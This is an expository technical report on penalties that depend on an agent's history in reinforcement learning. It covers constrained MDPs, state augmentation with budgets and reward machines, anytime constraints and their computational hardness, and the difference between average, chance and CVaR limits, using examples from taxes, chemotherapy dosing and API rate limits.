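# Penalties that depend on an agent's accumulated history of actions

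## What is a penalty that depends on past actions?

A history-dependent penalty is a loss or harm that results from an action and varies with the agent's earlier actions, even when the visible situation is the same. For example, the tax on a sale of shares depends on what the seller paid for them. A dose of certain cancer drugs endangers the heart more if the patient has already had many doses. A web service answers a program's first 5,000 requests in an hour and refuses the next one. Buyers on an auction site pay more to a seller with a long, clean record than to a newcomer offering the same goods.

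Such penalties pose a particular problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The field's standard model, at least as researchers first write it down, cannot represent them.

### The standard model

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An agent, which may be a robot, a piece of software or a person, acts in an environment one step at a time. At step t the agent observes the state s_t, a description of the current situation, and picks an action a_t. The environment returns a reward r_t, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes or remembers. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a course of treatment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's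 goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything that chance decides.

In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so earlier steps matter only through their effect on the current state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a simple task that breaks this restriction. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee, but only if someone asked for coffee earlier and has not yet received it. If the state covers only what people are requesting and receiving right now, the robot can take the same action in the same state on two occasions and earn the reward on only one of them. A robot that learns as if the reward were Markovian cannot tell the two occasions apart. It may settle on always making coffee or on never making it,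 depending on how often people ask and how much effort coffee takes.

In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) suggest that tasks whose rewards depend on history are more the norm than the exception. They give the example of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, where operators must carry out the steps in a fixed order. Murphy likewise thinks that reward functions will in general need to depend on more than the current state. Neither work includes a count of cases, so these are informed impressions, but it is hard to think of many real jobs where the worker's earlier actions never matter.

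### One state, one action, two costs

Two investors each own 100 shares of the same company and sell them all today at $50 a share. One bought at $20 a share and the other at $45. *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*, from the US tax agency (the IRS), defines the gain as the sale price less the "basis", which is generally what the owner paid. The first investor therefore gains $3,000 and the second $500. If both held the shares for more than a year and pay the 15% rate, the first owes $450 and the second $75. Their current state and action are the same, so the difference in tax comes from the price each paid in the past.

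In an ordinary MDP, the cost of a step is a function c(s_t, a_t). A history-dependent penalty is a function c(h_t, a_t), where h_t is the whole history s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on up to s_t, and where at least two histories that end in the same state give the same action different costs. Gaon and Brafman define the general case this way, as a function that assigns a number to every finite sequence of states and actions, but they note that this definition is too complex to be practical because there are infinitely many sequences. In practice, people compute the next penalty from a running record of past actions, such as a total, a list of purchases or a rating. Adding this record to the state, which is called state augmentation, makes the penalty Markovian again. Whether a penalty is history-dependent therefore depends on how the state is described. For example, a tax on the gain from a sale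 is no longer history-dependent once the state includes the purchase price along with the market price.

The simplest running record is a total, and it needs a little notation. Let c_t be the cost at step t, and C_t = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{t−1} the total cost before that step. The budget d is the largest total allowed. The remaining budget is z_t = d − C_t, so it starts at z_0 = d and shrinks by each cost in turn:

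z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

The symbols d and z_t come from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), whose update rule also allows for discounting. Under discounting, a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is somewhat below 1, and the rule becomes z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ. With d = 10, γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 at every step, the remaining budget stays at 10 forever, because the discounted costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to exactly 10. An agent could therefore keep within this budget while doing a unit of harm at every step, without end. The budgets below have no discount unless stated otherwise.

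### Four ways for the past to enter

**A cap on a total** lets the agent act freely until the total reaches a limit, and then the agent must stop. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes such a cap for programs that use GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. An ordinary logged-in user can make 5,000 requests an hour. Each reply includes the number of requests remaining, which corresponds to z_t. Once it reaches zero, the servers refuse further requests until the hourly window resets, and GitHub may ban a program that keeps trying.

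Some caps never reset. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) limits an astronaut's dose from spaceflight to less than 600 millisieverts over a whole career, regardless of age or sex. NASA estimates that the journey to Mars adds about 1.5 millisieverts a day, so a 90-day leg adds 135. A veteran who has already received 500 therefore can't fly a leg that a newcomer can, even if the ship, the route and their current health are the same.

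**A penalty can depend on the running total.** Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart muscle, and the danger grows with the total dose over a lifetime. In its prescribing information, Pfizer puts the probability of heart-muscle disease at 1 to 2% for a total of 300 mg per square metre of body surface, 3 to 5% at 400, 5 to 8% at 450 and 6 to 20% at 500. Increasing the total from 300 to 400 therefore adds two or three percentage points, and increasing it from 400 to 450 adds about the same amount, though the extra dose is half as large.

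The penalty depends on history because of the shape of that curve. If f(D) is the harm from a total dose D, a further dose x adds harm of f(D + x) − f(D). If f were a straight line through zero, D would cancel, a dose of a given size would always add the same harm, and the doctor could ignore past doses when assessing the next one. Pfizer describes the risk as "generally proportional" to cumulative exposure, but its own figures rise faster than that. Income tax has the same structure, except that the rate rises in steps. The rate on most long-term gains is 0, 15 or 20%, depending on the seller's taxable income for the year.

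**A charge matched to one earlier action.** The tax on the share sale also depends on what the investor paid for those particular shares and when, so it cannot be calculated from a total alone. If the investor with the $3,000 gain had bought the shares eleven months ago instead of years ago, the gain would count as short-term and be taxed at the rates for ordinary income. The charge can also be negative. An investor whose losses exceed gains can generally deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income in a year and carry the rest forward. Sootla and colleagues assume that costs are never negative, so their budgets would need some adjustment to represent a tax bill.

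**The penalty can be a loss imposed by others who remember.** Buyers recall or look up how a seller has behaved and decide for themselves what to offer, with no official schedule to follow. To measure the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one under the dealer's usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under the usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. That figure is the discount for having no history, and the discount for having a bad one may be larger or smaller.

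Of these, only the cap is a hard limit. With the others, an agent can accept the penalty and go ahead, which is sensible whenever the reward is worth more. For example, an investor who needs the money sells and pays the tax. Under a cap, units up to the limit carry no penalty, and units beyond it are unavailable. A short-sighted agent therefore uses its units carelessly until none are left, while a far-sighted one saves them for the occasions that matter most.

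In practice, caps and penalties are harder to separate. Many caps are cutoffs that somebody chose for a harm that grows gradually. NASA ties its limit of 600 millisieverts to a mean 3% risk of death from cancer, and nothing special happens in the body at 601. A strict limit can also be loosely enforced. GitHub's servers enforce their limit automatically, whereas a career dose limit holds only as long as somebody keeps count and mission planners act on it.

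### Three questions to keep apart

People who make claims about these penalties often fail to distinguish between whether anyone can write the penalty down, whether an agent can learn it, and whether obeying the record prevents the harm.

The penalty is usually easy to write down. Gaon and Brafman state that, except in pathological cases, a designer can make the reward Markovian by adding enough information to the state. For a tax or a request limit, the rules are already published. A reputation penalty is harder to specify because it consists of other people's reactions, so the designer would need to model how the buyers react.

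A correct penalty formula may still give an agent very little to learn from. If the penalty applies only when the budget runs out, the agent gets no feedback from it for most of a run, and Murphy notes that agents struggle when feedback is that rare. Gaon and Brafman prove that one family of their methods, which learns the missing record along with the policy, converges to the best policy if training continues indefinitely. The proof assumes that a record with finitely many settings is enough and that the agent keeps trying every action occasionally. It doesn't show how well an agent performs after a realistic amount of training.

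An agent that has learned the rule perfectly can still cause harm if its record is incomplete. Pfizer instructs doctors to include earlier doses of related drugs in the doxorubicin total. A system that counted only doxorubicin would start at zero for a patient previously treated with those drugs, and could damage the patient's heart while staying within its limit. Better training would not help, because the agent is already applying the rule correctly to the record it has.

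### Constrained MDPs and the price of a unit of cost

The usual way to put a budget into reinforcement learning is the constrained MDP, which researchers credit to Altman (1999). The agent collects rewards and costs separately. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem as maximising J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected total reward and cost under policy π, and d is the budget. Because the limit applies to an expectation, single runs may exceed it.

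Most algorithms for this problem replace the limit with a penalty. The agent maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose that d = 10 and λ = 2. A policy with reward 50 and cost 13 scores 50 − 2 × 3 = 44, and loses to a policy with reward 46 and cost 10, which scores 46. At λ = 1 the first policy would win, 47 to 46, even though it exceeds the limit. The algorithm therefore has to find a suitable λ during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a procedure that alternates between improving the policy a little and adjusting λ. The multiplier tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit and to fall while the policy's cost is below it.

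In this basic scheme, λ changes between rounds of training but stays fixed within any one run. Although the constraint caps the total cost, each unit of cost adds the same penalty, however much the agent has already accumulated. Sootla and colleagues likewise criticize the policies that researchers commonly train this way for choosing actions from the current state alone, when the sensible action depends on how much of the budget is left.

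## Why does the agent need a running record, and how is it added?

Suppose an agent can use a machine at any of ten steps. Each use earns a reward of 5. The first three uses carry no penalty, and every later one carries a penalty of 10, so a later use loses 5 overall. An agent that counts its uses stops after three and earns 15.

Now take away both the count and the clock. Every step looks the same to the agent, so all it can do is use the machine with some fixed probability p. At p = 1 it earns 50, pays for seven uses and ends at −20. At p = 0 it earns nothing. In between, the number of uses N varies from run to run, and the expected result is

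50p − 10 × E[max(N − 3, 0)]

where E stands for the average over runs. At p = 0.29 the agent makes 2.9 uses on average, which bring in 14.5. On average 0.508 of those uses come after the third, and they cost 5.08. That leaves about 9.4, and no other p does noticeably better. The agent loses in both directions: about 41% of runs end with free uses left over, and about 32% go past the third use and pay.

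In this example a clock would work as well as a counter, because the agent could use the machine at the first three steps and then stop. A clock is no longer enough once chance affects the number of uses. Suppose the machine is available only half the time, at random. An agent that counts its uses can use the machine the first three times it is available, which earns 14.67 on average. An agent that sees the current step and whether the machine is available, but not the count, can only choose in advance the steps at which it will use the machine if available. Its best plan is to try at five or six of the ten steps. Trying at five earns an average of 12.5 before charges of 2.19, leaving 10.31.

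The counter helps because it makes the penalty Markovian. If n is the number of earlier uses, a use is worth 5 when n is below 3 and −5 otherwise. The agent can then follow the rule "use the machine if n is below 3".

### What a reward without memory cannot express

A designer cannot always avoid the counter by choosing the reward cleverly, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. A reward expresses the first kind if it makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

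One example resembles XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are two states and two actions, and an acceptable policy takes action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then both actions must be optimal in each state, because one optimal policy takes action 1 there and the other takes action 2. A policy that takes action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, even though it is unacceptable. This happens because a Markov reward scores the choice in each state separately, while the task depends on the combination of choices. If the agent's state included its choice in the other state, a designer could penalize the agent for repeating that choice.

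Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all the rest. Once the state also includes the direction of the first move, a small reward for each move in that direction is enough to rank them highest.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments are a poor guide to how often a real designer would run into the problem. However, the same work also provides a practical algorithm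 that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Limits on cost are among the objectives that a single Markov reward generally cannot express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same order as an objective over several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. "Maximise this reward, provided that the other one reaches a threshold" is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy reaches the threshold. With the Lagrange multiplier λ fixed, the agent maximises a weighted sum of reward and cost, so outside these cases no value of λ ranks all policies as the constrained problem does.

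Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markov reward cannot reproduce a curved function of another reward's total. The harm from doxorubicin is such a function because it rises faster than the total dose. If a designer leaves the total dose out of the state, no Markov reward can capture that harm.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training rarely finds the optimal policy and the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does produce. A weaker standard requires only that one particular policy be optimal, and some Markov reward can meet it if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The weaker standard wouldn't help in the machine example, because "use it three times, then stop" takes different actions in what looks like the same state. All these results assume a fixed set of states, so enlarging the state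 can get around them.

### Ignoring past costs under an every-run limit

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) shows how much an agent can lose by not keeping track of its past costs. An anytime constraint requires the total cost to stay within the budget at every step of every run. In one example, the cost is the fuel a car burns, the budget is the size of its tank, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. The limit has to hold throughout the journey because a car that runs out of fuel can't reach the next petrol station. If costs are never negative, the total can't fall, so a run that ends within the budget was within it at every step.

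Their proof uses a problem with one state, two actions and two steps:

1. At the first step, either action costs d, the whole budget, with probability 1/2. Otherwise it costs nothing.
2. At the second step, action 1 earns x and costs d. Action 0 earns nothing and costs nothing.
3. An agent that remembers the first cost takes action 1 only if that cost was zero. It never exceeds the budget, and it earns x in half of all runs, or x/2 on average.
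4. An agent that forgets the first cost takes action 1 with some probability p, whatever happened earlier. With probability p/2 it pays d twice and ends at 2d.
5. The limit allows no such runs, so the forgetful agent must set p = 0. It then earns nothing.

The loss can be arbitrarily large because x can be. Adding a clock does not help, because the forgetful agent already knows which step it is on. A limit on the average total would allow p = 1/2, but the total would then be 2d in a quarter of runs.

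McMahan and Zhu also prove that the agent does not need to remember the separate costs. A policy that uses only the state, the step and the running total can do as well as one that uses the entire history. The agent does not need to randomise either, because for any policy that chooses at random, there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and whose highest possible total cost is no greater. In the machine example, randomising only made up for the missing count.

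### Records with finitely many settings

Some penalties depend only on whether something has happened. The coffee robot of the previous section needs to store only whether somebody is still waiting for coffee. It can do this with a finite automaton, which has finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them as events arrive. A request moves the automaton from "nobody waiting" to "somebody waiting", and a delivery moves it back. Gaon and Brafman pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton, which makes the reward Markovian in the pairs.

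Their agent doesn't know the right automaton at the start and has to learn it. One version uses L*, a classical algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of questions. The first is whether a given sequence of events earns the reward, which the agent answers by trying to reproduce the sequence. The second is whether the current guess at the automaton is right, which the agent answers by looking for a run that the guess misclassifies. Reproducing a sequence can take many attempts when outcomes are partly random, so in the implementation the agent labels a sequence as unrewarded after a set number of failures. This keeps training from stalling, but it can also teach the agent a wrong rule.

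An ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects a sequence. A Mealy machine attaches an output to every transition, so it can give rewards of different sizes along the way. A reward machine is more flexible still, because each transition selects a whole reward function. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four parts:

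- a finite set of machine states
- a starting state
- a rule that picks the next machine state from the current one and the latest step in the environment
- a reward function for each transition between machine states

A reward machine for the ten-step example needs four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more earlier uses. Each use moves the machine to the next state until it reaches the last, where it stays. A use made in any of the first three states gives a reward of 5, and a use made in the last gives −5.

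Reward machines are not the most general way to state an objective. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways by the rankings of policies each can produce. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can each express tasks that the other cannot. The same holds for reward machines and objectives based on long-run average reward. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no option is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

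For the penalties in this report, the main weakness of finite machines is that they count poorly. A machine needs a separate state for every value of the count, so tracking GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour would take 5,001 states. If an action can add any amount to the total, and nothing rounds or caps that total, no finite machine is large enough. It is simpler to store the number itself.

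### Records that are numbers

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) give a general recipe in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the score of a run is a function f of all the rewards or penalties in it. The designer adds a summary of the run so far to the state, and at each step rewards or penalizes the agent by the change in f since the previous step. These changes add up to the final value of f, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The formula for a further dose of doxorubicin, f(D + x) − f(D), follows this recipe, with the total dose D as the record.

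The size of the record depends on f:

| What the score depends on | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| The largest value so far | That value |
| The product of all values | The product so far |
| The average value | The total and the number of steps |
| The Sharpe ratio, an investor's average return divided by its standard deviation | The average return, the average squared return and the number of steps |
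| An arbitrary function of the run | In the worst case, the full list of values |

Storing the full list always works, but the list grows with every step. Nägele and colleagues state a condition under which a fixed-size record is enough, but they warn that this condition may be hard to check in practice.

In a test of the recipe on a simulated lunar lander, some agents were penalized for their top speed over the whole flight and kept a record of their top speed so far. Others were penalized at every step for the square of their current speed. The agents with the record consistently found a better trade-off between keeping top speed down and landing well. In a test on stock-market investing, the record let agents train on the exact Sharpe ratio. They reached 13.3 in the training years, against 10.5 for agents trained on a standard approximation. In later test years, the two groups scored 0.51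 and 0.53, with no significant difference. The agents had overfitted to past prices.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

In Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues use the remaining budget as the record. With discounting, the agent must keep c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … at or below d. Costs are never negative, so this is the same as keeping every partial sum at or below d. The unspent amount before step t is

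w_t = d − (c_0 + γc_1 + … + γ^{t−1}c_{t−1})

and step t reduces it by γ^t c_t. That update depends on t, so an agent using w_t would also have to keep track of the time. Dividing by γ^t removes the problem. With z_t = w_t/γ^t,

z_{t+1} = (w_t − γ^t c_t)/γ^{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

which is the update rule given in the previous section. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so z_t is negative exactly when the agent has overspent.

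The designer then changes the reward so that the agent receives its usual r(s_t, a_t) while z_t is zero or more, and minus infinity once z_t is negative. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a cost instead, so in their version the cost becomes infinite.) A policy with any chance of exceeding the limit therefore has an expected reward of minus infinity, so an agent that only maximises an average still stays within the limit on every run.

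This construction makes the Bellman equation available again. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on that equation, which for an ordinary MDP is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β E V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the largest expected total reward obtainable from there on. The next state is s′, and β is the discount on rewards. The equation lets an algorithm judge an action by looking one step ahead, provided that the problem is Markovian. A limit on a total breaks this condition, and adding z to the state restores it. The next z follows from the current z, state and action, and so does the changed reward, which we can write r̃:

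V(s, z) = max over a of [ r̃(s, z, a) + β E V(s′, z′) ]

If the three free uses in the machine example are a strict budget, with d = 3, a cost of 1 per use and no discounting, the equation gives a value of 5 × min(k, z) when k steps and z uses are left. With three steps and three uses left, using the machine now gives 5 plus the value of two steps and two uses, which is 10, for a total of 15. Waiting gives only 10, so the agent uses the machine. When z = 0, another use would make z negative, so the agent waits. At the start, the value is 5 × min(10, 3) = 15, the same as in the opening example.

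Infinite penalties are hard to compute with, so in practice Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n. They prove that the Bellman equation holds for every finite n, under mild technical conditions, and that the values approach those of the strict problem as n grows. With a finite n, however, a big enough reward can again outweigh the penalty for exceeding the budget. The formula also uses the value of z_t from before the agent acts, so in a run with a last step, overspending on that step would go unpenalized unless the designer also checks the budget afterwards. The theory avoids this by assuming that runs never end.

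### A damage budget

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler record. Each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and no run may contain more than d units. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best plan is to go left d times and then right. An agent that sees only its position has to go right immediately, because with any fixed chance of going left it could exceed the limit.

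Their record starts at d and falls by one with each unit of damage. It has no discount and takes only the values d, d − 1 and so on down to 0, so it makes the state space d + 1 times as large. Since the values are few, an algorithm can work out in advance the smallest remaining budget that makes each action safe. Castellano and colleagues call this k*(s, a), and it satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

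where the damage term is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. Suppose that crossing a bridge may cause one unit of damage and that the only road beyond it may cause another. Then k* for stepping onto the bridge is 2, and an agent with one unit left should stay off it, even though the bridge alone would not exceed the budget.

The agent rules out every action whose k* is larger than its remaining budget and looks for reward among the rest. A Sauté RL agent has to learn to avoid these actions from penalties that arrive only after it has exceeded its budget. However, k* does not reflect how likely the damage is. Damage that happens once in a million crossings counts as much as damage that happens every time, so the agent may give up a lot of reward to avoid a tiny risk. A limit that must hold in every run requires this caution, and a designer who finds it excessive probably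 wants a different kind of limit.

### Charging for changes in a potential

Some tasks, such as controlling a radio transmitter, have no natural end, and the designer cares about long-run averages of reward and cost. An infinite penalty for exceeding the cost limit suits these tasks badly, because a brief excess does no lasting harm to the average. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) proposes a gentler penalty.

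Their record is the accumulated violation, written v_t here. It starts at 0. When a step costs more than the permitted average, v rises by the excess, and when a step costs less, v falls by the saving. A function Φ, called a potential, assigns a penalty level to each value of v. The agent's reward at each step is

r_t − [Φ(v_{t+1}) − Φ(v_t)]

so it pays when v rises into higher penalty levels and gets money back when v falls again. Over T steps the charges telescope: the intermediate values of Φ cancel, as in the general recipe above, Φ(v_0) is zero, and the total is

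(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}) − Φ(v_T)

Only the final violation matters, however the agent got there.

The potential they chose is a Huber potential, which is flat, then curved, then straight:

- Φ(v) = 0 if v ≤ 0
- Φ(v) = Λv²/(2W) if 0 < v ≤ W
- Φ(v) = Λ(v − W/2) if v > W

The slope of Φ is the extra penalty per added unit of violation, v. It starts at 0, rises steadily to Λ at v = W, and then stays at Λ. Suppose Λ = 2 and W = 10. If v goes from 0 to 1, then to 2 and back to 1, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1, then another of 0.3, and then gets the 0.3 back, which leaves a net penalty of 0.1 = Φ(1). Moving from 5 to 6 adds 1.1. Any unit increase beyond 10, such as moving from 100 to 101, adds 2.

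The bounded slope matters because v can grow for as long as the task runs. If Φ were quadratic everywhere, the penalty for moving v from 100 to 101 would be 20.1, and the penalty for one step would have no upper limit. Guarantees of fast learning in ordinary MDPs require rewards to stay within a fixed range. With the Huber potential, the penalty for one step never exceeds about Λ.

Capping the penalty rate also brings a risk, since an agent might gain more by violating the limit forever than it loses to the maximum penalty. Yu and colleagues prevent this by assuming that some policy satisfies the limit with a known margin to spare and setting Λ, the maximum rate, to 2 divided by that margin. In problems of this kind, loosening the limit by one unit adds at most 1 divided by the margin to the reward, so the maximum rate is at least double the possible gain. A designer who doesn't know the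 margin would have to estimate it.

With these settings, they prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as √T, with high probability. Over 10,000 steps, √T is 100, or 1% of the steps, though the constants can be large because they grow with the numbers of states and actions. Their method is the first computationally efficient one to achieve this rate under their assumptions, which allow environments where some policies get stuck in one region. Earlier efficient methods achieved only T^{2/3}. Part of the improvement comes from keeping the reward function fixed. A Lagrange multiplier that changes during training keeps changing the agent's goal, whereas here the penalty changes only when v, which is part of the state, changes.

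With the refunds, an agent that has accumulated 50 units less than its limit allows can later exceed the limit by 50 units without penalty. This is reasonable for an average, such as a transmitter's average delay, but would be wrong for many other harms. For example, a month without doxorubicin doesn't reduce the total dose a patient has already received.

### What the record costs to compute

Adding a record multiplies the number of states by the number of values the record can take. For anytime constraints, McMahan and Zhu measure this by D, the largest number of different running totals the agent could face at any one step. Storing the best policy takes space proportional to H × S × D, where H is the number of steps and S is the number of original states. If every action adds 0 or 1 to the total, D is at most H + 1. If the agent can choose whether to add 1 at the first step, 2 at the next,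 then 4, 8 and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, and D reaches 2^H. Their method limits D by starting from a total of zero and including only the totals the agent can reach through actions with no immediate risk of exceeding the budget.

The method of Yu and colleagues rounds v to a grid of up to 4T^{3/2} + 1 values, or about four million for T = 10,000 steps. This mostly adds computation, since a larger state space does not always require the agent to gather more experience. The rule for updating v is known, and v does not affect how the rest of the environment behaves, so their algorithm pools everything it learns about a state and action across all values of v.

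That computation can be unavoidable. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into an MDP. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At step i, the agent either takes item i, which earns its value and adds its weight to a running total, or leaves it. The total may not exceed the budget, which is the bag's capacity. The best policy selects the most valuable set that fits, so an efficient method for finding it would also solve every knapsack problem efficiently.

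With two or more limits, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. For example, an agent might go through a list of whole numbers, adding each one to either of two totals, where the limit on each total is half the sum of the list. A policy stays within both limits only if it splits the list into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. Accepting a lower reward doesn't help, because the hard part is finding any policy that stays within both limits.

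These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. McMahan and Zhu describe two ways to avoid the difficulty.

If the computer stores each cost with k bits of precision and there is one limit, the number of possible totals, D, is at most H × 2^{k+1}, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps and 8-bit costs, D is at most 51,200, which is manageable. Counting requests to a website produces even fewer possible totals, because each request adds exactly 1.

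If a little overspending is acceptable, the agent can round each cost down before adding it to the record, which leaves far fewer totals to consider. With a budget of 100, 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, it can round to multiples of 0.1, so the record is never more than 10 below the true total. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly, and it overspends by at most 10%. The computation is fast as long as no single cost is enormous compared with the budget. In tests on random knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded method handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

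If the limit must hold exactly, the agent can plan with a slightly smaller budget, so that its total stays within the real budget despite rounding errors. The reward may then drop sharply. For example, if the only valuable action uses the whole budget, planning with even 1% less rules it out, and the agent gets no reward.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later widened the range of tractable cases. Its algorithm approximates the best deterministic policy as closely as desired, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the accuracy required. It covers average limits, every-run limits and anytime constraints, but only one limit at a time.

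McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to any fixed number of limits, including mixtures of different kinds, if the agent may exceed each one by a small amount. For example, a self-driving car might have a strict limit on fuel and an average limit on emissions. A running total is not enough for an average limit, because the amount the agent may use in one outcome depends on the amount it would use in the others. The agent therefore records an allowance for the future and shares it among the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. With an allowance of 10, an action that uses 2, and two equally likely next states, it could assign 4 to one state and 12 to the other, since 2 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 10.

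Several agents with separate budgets make the problem harder, because one agent's actions can change which actions keep another within its budget. McMahan proves in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2024) that even in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, finding any pair of policies that keeps both players within budget is NP-hard. The computation still takes polynomial time under either of the same two conditions: the costs need few digits, or the players may overspend slightly and no cost is too large compared with the budget.

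## Should the limit hold on average or in every run?

Suppose each run offers an agent one job. Accepting it brings a reward of 40 and a cost of 20, while declining it brings neither. The limit on cost is 10. If the agent accepts on a fair coin flip, its average cost is 10, which satisfies an average limit even though half its runs have a cost of 20, double the limit. No policy earns more under an average limit, because accepting more often would push the average cost above 10 and accepting less often would earn less.

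### Five limits on the same runs

Whether the coin-flipping agent obeys the limit depends on which statistic the limit applies to. An average limit requires E[Z] ≤ 10, where Z is the total cost of a run, and the coin-flipping agent meets this exactly.

A chance constraint caps the share of runs that may exceed the limit, for example at 5%. The coin flip exceeds 10 in 50% of runs, so it violates this constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) expresses the constraint through the value at risk. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number z such that the total is z or less in at least a share α of runs. For the coin flip, the value at risk at level 0.95 is 20.

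A chance constraint ignores how far a run goes over. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes that into account by averaging the cost of the worst runs, which at level 0.95 are the worst 5%. The formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) ]

For the coin flip at α = 0.95, the bracket equals ν + 20 × ½ × (20 − ν) = 200 − 9ν when ν is between 0 and 20. Its minimum is 20, at ν = 20, so the coin flip also fails a CVaR limit of 10.

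An every-run limit requires Z ≤ 10 in every run, and an anytime constraint applies the same limit at every step. The coin flip fails both. A run that spends 15 and then gets 5 back ends at 10, so it meets the every-run limit but breaks the anytime constraint.

Two more policies show the difference between these limits. One receives a penalty of 9 in 99% of runs and 109 in the rest, and the other always receives a penalty of 10.

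| Statistic | 0 or 20, equally likely | 9, but 109 in 1% of runs | Always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of runs above 10 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Value at risk, level 0.95 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| CVaR, level 0.95 | 20 | 29 | 10 |
| Most expensive run | 20 | 109 | 10 |

An average limit does not distinguish between the three policies. A 5% chance constraint accepts the policy with the rare cost of 109 and rejects the coin flip, whereas CVaR ranks the coin flip as the safer of the two. A chance constraint also gives an agent no reason to avoid further costs once a run has exceeded the limit, because a total of 11 counts the same as a total of 109. Chow and colleagues recommend chance constraints for problems with a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

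The choice of limit also determines how often the agent should accept the job. Under the average limit, it accepts half the time and earns 20 per run on average. Under a 5% chance constraint, it accepts 5% of the time and earns 2. Under a CVaR limit of 10 at level 0.95, it accepts 2.5% of the time and earns 1, because half of the worst 5% of runs then cost 20 and the other half cost 0, for an average of 10. Under either of the strictest limits, it never accepts and earns nothing.

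### Why average limits are easier to optimise

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe a policy by the probability q_h(s, a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected total cost is then

Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a)

summed over all steps, states and actions. Expected reward has the same form, so both are linear in q. A computer can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for linear problems that runs in polynomial time. Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, as the previous section explained.

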